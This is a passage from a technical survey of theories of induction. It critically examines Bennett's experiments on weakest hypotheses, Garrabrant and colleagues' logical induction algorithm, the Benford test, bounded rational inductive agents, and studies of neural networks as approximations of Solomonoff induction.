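Bennett wrote each sum or product as a string of eight bits, with four bits of input and four of output. Four input bits are enough for two numbers from 0 to 3, so 2 + 3 = 5 could be written as 10110101. Each operation has sixteen such strings. In each trial, the program:

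1. chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from all sixteen strings, so that the task was to restore it
2. drew a random sample of the strings as training examples
3. searched for the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that were correct for the sample
4. compared what each hypothesis permitted with all sixteen correct strings.

The number of examples ranged from 4 to 14, with 75 to 256 trials for each number. The published tables give results for 6, 10 and 14 examples. "Exact" is the share of trials, with a 95% confidence interval, in which the hypothesis permitted all sixteen correct strings and no wrong ones. "Recovered" is the average share of the sixteen correct strings that the hypothesis permitted.

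| Operation | Examples | Exact, weakest | Exact, shortest | Recovered, weakest | Recovered, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 | .75 | .48 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 | .91 | .69 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 | .98 | .91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 | .74 | .58 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 | .86 | .78 |
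| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 | .96 | .93 |

According to the abstract, the weakest hypothesis generalized at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both figures come from the trials with six examples, where successes were rarest. The 1.1 is the ratio of .11 to .10, two rates whose confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The widths of the intervals imply about 256 trials, so the difference is roughly 29 successes against 26.

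The ratio of 5 is .05 divided by .01. If there were 256 trials here too, these rounded rates correspond to about 12 successes for the weakest hypothesis and 2 for the shortest. One more success for the shortest would have made the ratio 4, and one fewer would have made it 12. The interval for the lower rate also extends below zero, which shows that the method used to calculate it isn't reliable for so few successes.

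Later papers make the range sound larger by calling it a "110 – 500% improvement". The phrase appears in Bennett's 2024 paper and in *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025), a two-page summary of the thesis. A rate that is 110% of another is a 10% improvement, and a rate that is 500% of another is a 400% improvement.

The results for 10 and 14 examples are much better evidence. For both operations, the weakest hypothesis was exactly right about two to three times as often as the shortest, and none of the intervals overlap. After 14 examples of addition, the figures imply that the weakest hypothesis succeeded in about 51 of 75 trials and the shortest in about 18. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both hypotheses came from the same training sample in each trial, so a count of the trials in which only one succeeded would have been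 even more informative, but the tables don't include one.

The "recovered" columns are harder to interpret. The measure ignores wrong strings, so it favors weak hypotheses by design, and a hypothesis that permitted every possible string would score a perfect 1. Any hypothesis that is correct for the training sample recovers at least that sample, which is 6/16 or .38 of the strings with six examples, .63 with ten and .88 with fourteen. The shortest hypothesis scored .48, .69 and .91, only slightly better than a list of the examples would.

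### A test far from uniform

The theorem is about an average over all tasks, but the experiment used only two operations and eight possible positions for the missing bit. It therefore had at most sixteen parent tasks, all simple arithmetic.

Suppose the right value of the missing bit were an independent coin toss for each of the sixteen inputs, which is the closest the format allows to uniformly distributed tasks. After 14 examples, two bits would remain unknown, and no method could get both right more than a quarter of the time on average. The limit would be 1 in 64 after 10 examples and 1 in 1,024 after 6. The weakest hypothesis got 68% on addition after 14 examples, which was possible only because addition has a pattern and the hypotheses suited it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the theorem, whose assumption would have made such a score impossible.

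After 14 examples, the shortest hypothesis was exactly right 24% of the time on addition and 21% on multiplication. A program that memorized the examples and guessed the last two bits at random would have scored about 25%. With fewer examples, the shortest hypothesis did better than guessing, so it had found some of the pattern. But its results after 14 examples suggest that this measure of length is poorly suited to arithmetic.

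In a programming language with a plus sign, the rule for addition takes a few characters, and the shortest program that fits ten sums is very likely to be the right one. Bennett used propositional logic, which builds statements from "and", "or" and "not" and has no short way to express carrying a digit. The experiment shows that weakness beat description length in that language on the two operations tested, but it did not include Solomonoff induction.

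The weakest hypothesis also depended on the choice of language. According to the paper, the possible statements were all the propositional logic expressions about eight bits, which can describe any set of 8-bit strings. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest correct hypothesis in that language would forbid only the 14 wrong completions of those examples. It would permit both values of the missing bit for the other two inputs, so it could never be exactly right. Since the reported rate is 68%, the program must have searched a smaller class of rules or stopped before it reached the weakest one. Something other than the preference for weakness therefore led it to choose hypotheses that ruled out a value of the missing bit for unseen inputs.

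### Weakness and the choice of vocabulary

Bennett mainly objects that simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form rather than of what the hypothesis does. The 2024 paper proves this for the extreme case in which the vocabulary contains every possible fact. A single fact can then replace any statement, so every hypothesis has a description of length 1 and length can't guide the choice between them.

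This is a good argument against treating any one description length as objective. But weakness counts statements in a language, so it also changes with the vocabulary. In a vocabulary with the facts "day", "night" and "sunny", where it can be sunny only by day, the statement "day" has two completions and "night" has one. If we add "moonlit" and "starry", both possible only at night, "night" has four completions and "day" still has two. The order has reversed although nothing about day or night has changed. The thesis accepts that how far a system can maximize weakness depends on its vocabulary, and proposes choosing the vocabulary with this in mind.

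The vocabulary also determines whether a task has a correct hypothesis. In *A Reply to “Is Complexity an Illusion?”*, Simmons (2024) tried to express the very simple task of labeling red inputs "red" and blue inputs "blue". The vocabulary had four facts, two for the colors and two for the labels, and any combination could be true together, which gives sixteen statements. A hypothesis in this theory is a list of facts that must all hold. Simmons checked all sixteen statements, by hand and with a short program, and found that none was a correct hypothesis. A hypothesis that includes the label "red" rules out the right answer for blue inputs, and one that leaves out both labels permits wrong answers.

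The thesis replies that the vocabulary can include an extra fact that distinguishes the classes, and that a task with two classes is the parent of two tasks with one class each. An extra fact such as "the label matches the color" would solve the problem, but the programmer would have put that solution into the vocabulary, and Simmons's result still holds for the original four facts. Simmons suggests instead letting a hypothesis be a set of statements, one for each class.

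Simmons's reply concerns the definitions, not the arithmetic experiment. The thesis and the two-page summary both reuse the 2023 runs, and the thesis's tables give the same figures, so the evidence that weak hypotheses generalize better in practice seems to come from one program and two operations. A replication with other tasks and measures of length would take little compute, since the original has only 256 possible strings.

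### Why short hypotheses often work

Simple hypotheses often generalize well, even if simplicity doesn't cause generalization. The 2024 paper and the thesis explain this as confounding, in which a common cause makes two things go together. A physical system can store only a finite vocabulary. If it has room for a hundred words, it does better with words like "hot" and "wet", which apply in many situations, than with "sultry". Evolution and human designers therefore tend to give short forms to weak constraints, and short hypotheses generalize because they are usually weak. The thesis compares this to codes that give the most common messages the shortest codewords.

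The argument shows that such a correlation is possible, since one can choose a vocabulary in which the shorter of two statements is always the weaker. It doesn't show that this is why simplicity works in any real case. Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend description length more modestly, as a convenient way to order hypotheses. Length has a minimum of zero, so a learner that knows nothing about the problem can start with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until the right one is among them. They agree that other quantities with a natural minimum could be used in the same way.

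*The Wrong Razor* (2026), the latest statement of the theory, drops the uniform distribution over tasks. Its theorem is that the weakest correct hypothesis is the best choice under "exchangeable unseen requirements", which presumably means that the probability of a set of future requirements depends only on how many there are. If two of ten possible requirements arrive at random, a hypothesis compatible with eight of the ten has a probability of $\frac{8}{10} \times \frac{7}{9}$, or 62%, of being compatible with both, while one compatible with five has a probability of 22%. On this reading the theorem is plausible, because a hypothesis only has to be compatible with the requirements that arrive and isn't penalized for permitting too much. This is the inclusion test again, whereas the 2023 experiment scored exact matches.

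*The Wrong Razor* also shows that for any finite set of hypotheses, and any prior that gives each of them nonzero probability, there is a code whose lengths reproduce that prior to within a factor of two. For example, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.3 gets a codeword of two bits, and $2^{-2}$ is 0.25. The paper uses this to argue that simplicity can't be what makes a learner intelligent, since almost any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some code. A prior proportional to weakness also has such a code, in which weaker hypotheses never get longer codewords than stronger ones. A defender of description length could therefore accept the 2023 results and say that weakness won because it corresponds to a better code than formulas in propositional logic.

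## Running logical induction, whose guarantees hold only in the limit

Unlike Solomonoff induction or AIXI, logical induction is computable, so an experimenter can run it exactly instead of substituting an approximation. Testing the theory directly is still hard, because the algorithm is extremely slow and nearly everything theorists have proved about it concerns its behavior in the limit.

The theory deals with uncertainty that more thinking would remove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program but hasn't run it doesn't know the output, and observing the outside world wouldn't help. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it.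 If the digit is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day a deductive process adds some theorems to a public list. For example, on day $n$ it might list every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Traders then buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, and the reasoner has to accept every trade.

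A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day, in time at most polynomial in the day number. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and it must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. Without this condition, some sentences would have no workable price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would always be right. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

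We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all these assignments, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still states the criterion in essentially these terms.

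A logical inductor can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose it did, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 11, the trader would have risked no more than $5, and from then on its profit would grow by 50 cents a day forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion. The price of every theorem converges to $1. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high probability on the day the program reaches it, however long the proof takes. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the probability that the $n$th digit is a 7 converges to 10% as $n$ grows. The limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's prior, meaning they give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the prior gives it. Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because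 a program can compute the price on each day but not the limiting prices.

### Building the prices

The algorithm repeats the following steps every day:

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit or writes an invalid strategy makes no trade that day. On day $n$, only the first $n$ traders on the list take part.
2. **Cap their losses.** Make a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget under any assignment that fits the theorems so far.
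3. **Combine the orders.** Multiply the orders of trader $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$ and add them all up. The result is the order of a single large trader, the "trading firm".
4. **Find the prices.** Search through lists of fractions until the firm, trading at those prices, would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars under any assignment at all, even one that contradicts the theorems.

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search in the last step ends. Let $V(\phi)$ be the price of sentence $\phi$, and let $T(\phi)$ be the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, with negative numbers for sales. The adjustment rule

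$$V(\phi) \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(\phi))\big)$$

raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. Since strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The exact prices may not be fractions, which is why the algorithm allows a small gain each day.

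These gains add up to less than $1 over all time. If some trader exploited the market, one of its capped copies would too. The other copies in the firm can lose at most $2 between them after weighting, so the firm's profit would have no upper bound, contradicting the $1 limit.

The same accounting gives a bound for every finite day. Trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never gain more than

$$3 \times 2^{k+b}$$

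dollars. For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If this trader makes 50 cents from each bad price it finds, the bound allows more than 12 million bad prices. A trader whose program has 20 bits could easily be a million places down the list, since there are about a million such programs. The bound on its profit is then a number with about 300,000 digits, and the trader doesn't enter the market until day one million. In Solomonoff's mixture, by comparison, a 20-bit program limits the regret to about 20 bits.

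Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They describe the algorithm as "ultimately impractical". The price search alone is impractical, since with ten sentences and prices in whole cents there are about $10^{20}$ lists of prices, and checking each list means going through 1,024 truth assignments.

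The main obstacle to testing a logical inductor is that no program can compute how long to wait for its prices to become accurate. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the price, if the sentence is a theorem, stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below $1, so it would eventually fall outside a margin after the computed day, which would show that the sentence has no proof. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute these days. This holds for every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, so a faster algorithm would not remove the obstacle.

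### Two contradictory sentences

The price-finding step is easier to follow in a market small enough to work by hand. Let E be "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and O be "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd", and suppose the deductive process has already listed the theorem that exactly one of them is true. The only trader buys

$$1 - P(\text{E}) - P(\text{O})$$

shares of each sentence, and sells if this number is negative. One share of each is certain to pay $1 in total, so the trader profits whenever the prices don't add up to $1.

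| Price of E | Price of O | Shares of each bought | Gain if exactly one is true | Largest gain under any assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Applying the adjustment rule repeatedly doesn't help here, because it moves both prices from 0.30 to 0.70 and then back again. A search does find acceptable prices. On day 1 the allowed gain is 0.50, so prices of 0.40 and 0.40 are acceptable. They remain acceptable on day 2, when the allowed gain is 0.25, but not on day 3. By day 10 the two prices have to add up to within about 0.001 of $1.

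Prices of 0 and 1 pass every day, though there is no evidence that the digit is odd. If the search tries 0 and 1 before other fractions, the reasoner starts out completely certain about a digit it hasn't computed, and the trades of the market's only trader don't rule out these prices.

Suppose a foolish trader joins the market and buys one share of E every day at any price. Ignoring the small daily allowance, the only prices at which the combined order can't profit are 1 for E and 0 for O, so the foolish trader determines the prices. But it pays a dollar a day for shares that may turn out to be worthless. A $5 budget stops it after five days, and the first trader alone determines the prices again. In the full algorithm, copies of the foolish trader with larger budgets keep trading, but their combined weight halves with each extra dollar spent.

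The price search does not use the theorems directly. If the deductive process proves on day 8 that the digit is odd, the first trader still makes no trades at prices of 1 for E and 0 for O, so the search may keep those prices. They change only when some trader bets on the proof, for example by buying $1 - P(\text{O})$ shares of O from day 8 onwards. The only prices that work are then 0 for E and 1 for O. A logical inductor gets all its knowledge through its traders, so from a run with a few traders we learn mostly about those traders.

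### A Python version

Alex Flint's implementation, *Logical induction in Python* (Monastic Academy), follows the construction above and favors "simplicity over efficiency". At each update, the user passes in a trading algorithm and an observation, a sentence to treat as true from then on. The code returns a price for each sentence relevant to the traders.

The example script makes two updates and prints these prices:

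| Sentence | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | 1 | 0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | 0 | 1 |
| If the sky is green, the world is round | not listed | 0 |

The prices after the first update are inconsistent as probabilities. A share of "the sky is blue" is priced at $1, while a share of "the sky is blue or green" is priced at $0. Anyone could sell the first, get the second for nothing, and be sure of at least a dollar's profit. This isn't necessarily a bug, because the code protects its prices only against the traders it has received so far, and evidently none of them made this trade. After the second update, the prices fit exactly one possible world, in which the sky is green and the world isn't round.

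A notebook that accompanies the code works through a single search. Its trader buys one share of "Socrates is a man" when the price is below 0.8 and none when it is above, with a short slope between the two to keep the strategy continuous. The search finds a price at which the trader buys nothing. Any price far enough above 0.8 would also have worked, so the result shows that the search works but not whether the prices are sensible.

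The code leaves out the theory's list of all possible traders and its theorem prover. The user supplies the traders and observations instead. Its logical language is also much weaker than arithmetic. It builds sentences by joining unanalyzed claims with "and", "or", "not" and "if", so a claim about a digit of π would be a label with no connection to π.

Even so, such a program is useful for checking that the construction's loss caps, combined order and price search work together, and that each day's gain stays within the allowance. It could also add up a trader's profits over a long run and compare them with the bound of $3 \times 2^{k+b}$. Any violation of the bound would mean there is a mistake in the code or the proof.

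No run of this kind can test whether the inductor becomes calibrated on the digits of π or whether it has self-trust. Self-trust means that if the inductor learns it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it already gives the sentence roughly that much. Stating this property requires sentences about the inductor's own future prices, which the code's language can't express. A richer language wouldn't be enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days, so no finite record can contradict the logical induction criterion, just as none can contradict Solomonoff's convergence guarantee.

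### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a numerical target a year before the logical induction paper. The test uses the sentences "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1" for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Each additional arrow denotes a faster-growing operation, so $3\uparrow 3$ is $3^3$, or 27, and $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and its first digit will probably never be known.

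These numbers are all powers of 3. Of all powers of 3, a fraction $\log_{10} 2$, or about 30.1%, begin with a 1, as Benford's law on first digits predicts. An algorithm passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for the sentences converge to this figure.

A programmer could pass by simply writing 0.301 into the code, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It covers any sequence of provable or disprovable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin to every fast program. More precisely, let a program $W$ of $k(W)$ bits pick out some of the sentences, and let $r$ be the share of the first $m$ picks that are provable. The sequence counts as patternless with probability $p$ if, for some constant $c$, all such programs satisfy

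$$|r - p| < \frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

so that no short program can find a subset where the frequency stays far from $p$.

The algorithm that passes this general test uses two programs to evaluate each candidate probability. One program proposes a class of sentences similar to the one in question. The other searches that class for a subset in which the frequency of provable sentences differs from the candidate. The algorithm picks the candidate for which the strongest evidence against it is weakest, preferring short programs in both roles.

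Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm passes the general test, but they report no run. For sentence number $N$, it takes time of order $T(N)\,N^4 \log T(N)$, where $T(N)$ is a chosen time limit of at least $N$ steps. For the millionth sentence, $N^4$ is $10^{24}$, and the competing programs are limited to fewer than 20 bits each. The original test with the towers of threes depends on the further conjecture that their first digits are patternless in the required sense.

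Running the algorithm would have shown little anyway. The first two numbers begin with 2 and 7, so the first two sentences are false, but we can't feasibly compute whether the rest are true. An experimenter could see whether the output approached 0.301, but not how often the sentences were true. A better experiment would use sequences whose answers we can compute slowly, such as digits of π at moderate positions, though the theorem gives no bound on how many sentences the algorithm would need.

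The Benford paper left open whether one algorithm could pass the general test and also converge to consistent probabilities for all sentences. *Logical Induction* proved that its algorithm has much the same two properties, again in the limit.

### Fewer traders and cheaper agents

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could weaken the criterion by allowing only traders that run in, say, quadratic time, which would give a "dumber" inductor with a better running time. Using a fixed, finite list of traders weakens the criterion further and gives a usable bound. Suppose there are 1,000 traders with equal weight and a budget of $1 each. By the same accounting as before, none of them can ever gain more than $1,999, whereas the weights in the full algorithm allow the thousandth trader a profit of more than $10^{300}$. But as with exact mixtures over small classes of predictors, the guarantee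 covers only what the programmer put on the list.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to decisions. In each round, a bounded rational inductive agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

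- Its own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit.
- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often although the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, it must have tested that hypothesis by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, one option might give a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1), and the other a known reward. If the agent can't predict the digits, it should learn to choose the digit when the known reward is below 0.5 and the known reward when it is above 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the agent need not do so from the start.

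An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one that has run out can bid again.

This takes far less computation than logical induction because the agent doesn't have to search for prices. If the hypotheses run in time $g(t)$, the agent needs only $g(t)$ times a factor that may grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

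A short experiment could also check one of the auction's guarantees. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, because no account can go below zero. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, for example, giving hypothesis $i$ an allowance of $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. The average overestimate over the first 1,000 rounds is then at most about 0.012.

How soon the agent finds a good option depends on the allowance. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 0.3, the tenth recommends one that always pays 0.5, each promises exactly that payoff, and the others promise nothing. The tenth has to save up more than 0.3 before it can win an auction, which takes about six trillion rounds under the suggested allowance. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$, which meets all the same conditions, it takes about 250 rounds, but the bound on the average overestimate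 over 1,000 rounds rises to about 0.10. After 1,000 rounds, an agent using the suggested allowance would still be earning 0.3, while one using the alternative would be earning 0.5, even though the same theorem covers both. Oesterheld and colleagues support their theory with proofs instead of experiments, and list as an open question whether it can help build better real-world systems.

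## Neural networks trained and tested as approximations of Solomonoff induction

Levin search starts over with each new problem, and AIXItl searches again at every step. A neural network can do most of the computation in advance by training on the outputs of a huge number of random programs and learning to predict how those outputs continue. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with standard network designs in *Learning Universal Predictors*.

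### Learning from random programs

Feeding coin tosses to the reference machine would be an easy way to sample from the Solomonoff prior if every program finished. Suppose that 70% of the sampled outputs that begin with ten zeros and then continue have an eleventh zero. To minimize its log loss on these samples, a network has to give an eleventh zero a probability of 70%. In general, the best probability for the symbol $a$ after $x$ is

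$$\frac{\text{number of samples that begin with } xa}{\text{number of samples that begin with } x \text{ and continue}}$$

Grau-Moya and colleagues cap program length, running time and output length so that sampling always finishes. They prove that this ratio converges to the capped prior's rescaled prediction as the number of samples grows, and that the capped prior converges to the full one as the caps rise. A network trained on the samples would converge too if it could represent these predictions and training found them, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic.

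Most random programs print nothing of interest, so it helps to favor instructions that tend to produce output. Another theorem in the paper shows that this preserves universality. Let $Q$ be a computable probability distribution over the machine's endless input that gives every finite beginning a positive probability and each infinite input zero probability. Sampling inputs from $Q$ instead of tossing coins then gives exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine. In the experiments' programming language, non-uniform sampling produced interesting programs 137 times as often as uniform sampling.

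Choosing the sampling method also means choosing a reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) suggests that an ideal learner would keep a prior over possible universal distributions and learn which one it faces, but notes that this is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

### What the caps leave out

The programs were in BrainPhoque, a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language. BrainPhoque's seven instructions move a pointer along a memory tape, add or subtract one at the current cell, jump, or print the cell's content as one of 17 symbols. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print at most 256 symbols.

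A program must average fewer than four steps per symbol, including the print instruction, to print all 256 symbols in 1,000 steps. The long training sequences therefore came from very simple loops. A program that tested each number for primality before printing the next symbol would run out of steps after a few symbols, however short its code. The step cap also excludes every program that needs more than 1,000 steps before it prints anything.

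Another limit is the amount of data. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all, so a sequence with a prior probability of one in a billion would probably never appear. If the network predicts such a sequence well, it does so by generalizing from other sequences, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

Some of the missing sequences may be the ones people care about, and adding them to the training data is a fairly easy remedy. By Li and Teng's bound, raising the share of a family of sequences in the training distribution from one in a million to 1% cuts the penalty for imperfect training on that family by a factor of 10,000, if the average gap stays the same. Li and Teng offer this as a reason to combine program-generated data with real data.

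### How the networks scored

Grau-Moya and colleagues compared five designs in three sizes each. Three were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory: a plain one and two with an added stack or tape. The fourth was the LSTM, a recurrent network with a more stable memory. The fifth was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which processes all the preceding symbols together. The largest transformer had six layers. Each network trained on one of three kinds of data:

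| Training data | Compared with | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees, up to 24 bits deep | Context tree weighting, which is optimal here | The large transformer matched it, and the large LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | The other networks | The large transformer was clearly best |
| Random BrainPhoque programs | A bound calculated from the generating program | Every network beat the bound, and larger ones did better |

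The context-tree result is the most informative because the correct predictions can be computed. A network trained only on samples learned to predict as well as an exact mixture over all the trees, so training can get very close to a Bayesian mixture when the class is small enough. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers did badly and the LSTMs did best. Context tree weighting works at any length, so the transformers must have learned something that matches it only over the training lengths.

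For the random programs there was no exact predictor to compare with, only an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's mixture. The bound was the loss from predicting with only the program that generated the sequence, after removing instructions that had no effect. The mixture does at least as well because it adds up the weights of all the programs that print the sequence. If a thousand different 40-bit programs print it, the bound is 40 bits but the mixture loses only about 30, so a network that lost 35 would beat the bound and still be 5 bits worse than the mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the bound as loose. Beating it shows that the networks learned a lot about the outputs of BrainPhoque programs, but not how close they came to the capped prior.

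The networks trained on random programs then had to predict the other kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the context trees, so some patterns from random programs are evidently useful elsewhere. The gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small, which is disappointing for a supposedly universal predictor, but it may be that few random BrainPhoque programs reverse strings or do arithmetic within 1,000 steps.

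### Networks with random weights

Other evidence comes from untrained networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, set a network's weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. This resembles running Solomonoff's machine on programs whose bits are chosen by coin toss, with weights in place of the bits.

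The functions were Boolean, meaning they take a few yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes a function completely, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If all were equally likely, 100 million samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. But the networks, many with ten layers, produced some functions repeatedly. Mingard and colleagues also tested functions of four and five inputs and varied the depth and the spread of the weights.

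To estimate a function's complexity, they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting substrings that have occurred before. If $\tilde K(f)$ is the estimate for function $f$, its frequency roughly followed

$$P(f) \approx 2^{-\tilde K(f)}$$

up to constants. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a weaker preference for simplicity would leave nearly all the probability on complex functions. This may help explain why large networks generalize at all, if real data also tend to be simple in the same sense.

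Mingard and colleagues call Lempel-Ziv complexity a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and point to a qualitative similarity with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the bias is interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating it as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. Since every predictor favors strings with short descriptions in some code, a match with one popular compressor only identifies one bias and leaves open which kinds of data that bias suits.

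The small size of the strings strengthens this objection. A truth table for seven inputs has only 128 bits, and a translator between two programming languages can easily be longer than that, so the invariance theorem is no help in determining which of these functions are simple. The measures also overlap. A function that almost always returns "no" is simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, by the length of its shortest logical formula and by the proportion of 1s in its table. The experiment is good evidence that random networks strongly favor some functions over others, but a bias toward lopsided or repetitive tables could explain much of the result.

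### Inequalities that run one way

The claims about language models go further. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, put forward four hypotheses for that paper and later work to examine:

- Transformers can be modeled as approximations of Solomonoff induction.
- They approximate it more closely than other sequence predictors do.
- The approximation holds when a trained transformer is making predictions.
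- Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, also approximates Solomonoff induction, with the whole training corpus as the data, and does so better than other training methods.

Grau-Moya and colleagues' results give the second hypothesis mixed support, since transformers led on the algorithmic tasks but LSTMs coped better with longer sequences.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, offer a theorem. They use a language model to compress a text $x$, and combine the compressed text with a decoder into a program that prints $x$. Adding up the weights of such programs gives a quantity $\overline M(x)$ with

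$$\overline M(x) \le M(x)$$

because these programs are among the ones that the Solomonoff prior counts. Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises $\overline M(x)$. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates the Solomonoff prior.

The inequality is correct, but it would also hold with Laplace's rule in place of the language model. Any computable predictor can be used to build a compressor, and the resulting programs always contribute something to $M(x)$. To conclude that $\overline M$ is close to $M$, we would also need to know that all the other programs contribute little. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim make this criticism in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) and note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work states the closeness as an assumption.

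Zenil and colleagues' own argument starts from the training objective. If the training data come from a distribution $P$ and the model's distribution is $Q$, the expected loss is

$$H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $H(P)$ doesn't depend on the model and the second term is zero only when $Q = P$. The objective therefore rewards matching the data, and nothing in it gives shorter programs more weight. This refutes the claim that minimizing loss is enough by itself to produce Solomonoff induction. It leaves open what a particular trained model does. If $P$ is the output of random programs, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment, matching the data means matching a Solomonoff prior, and Zenil and colleagues agree that a network could learn such a procedure internally.

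Troiani and Murfet (2026) have since proved a more precise link in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. They consider a model with adjustable parameters, such as a small neural network, and a Bayesian learner that averages over all parameter values instead of finding one set by training. The probability that this average gives to $n$ observations is called the evidence, $Z_n$.

Troiani and Murfet build one fixed machine that turns coin tosses into data with nearly the same probabilities. It picks a region of parameter space at random, prints an observation using the region's center, then narrows the region and continues. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step $t$ is at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 2.4 bits, however long the data. Solomonoff's prior includes this machine. Under some conditions on the model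 and the data, it follows that Solomonoff induction's total loss on $n$ observations, in natural-log units, exceeds the loss with the best parameters by at most

$$\lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + C$$

where $C$ stays bounded with high probability as $n$ grows. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how many parameters effectively matter, and $m$ is a related geometric quantity. In an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. It can be smaller when different parameter values give the same predictions.

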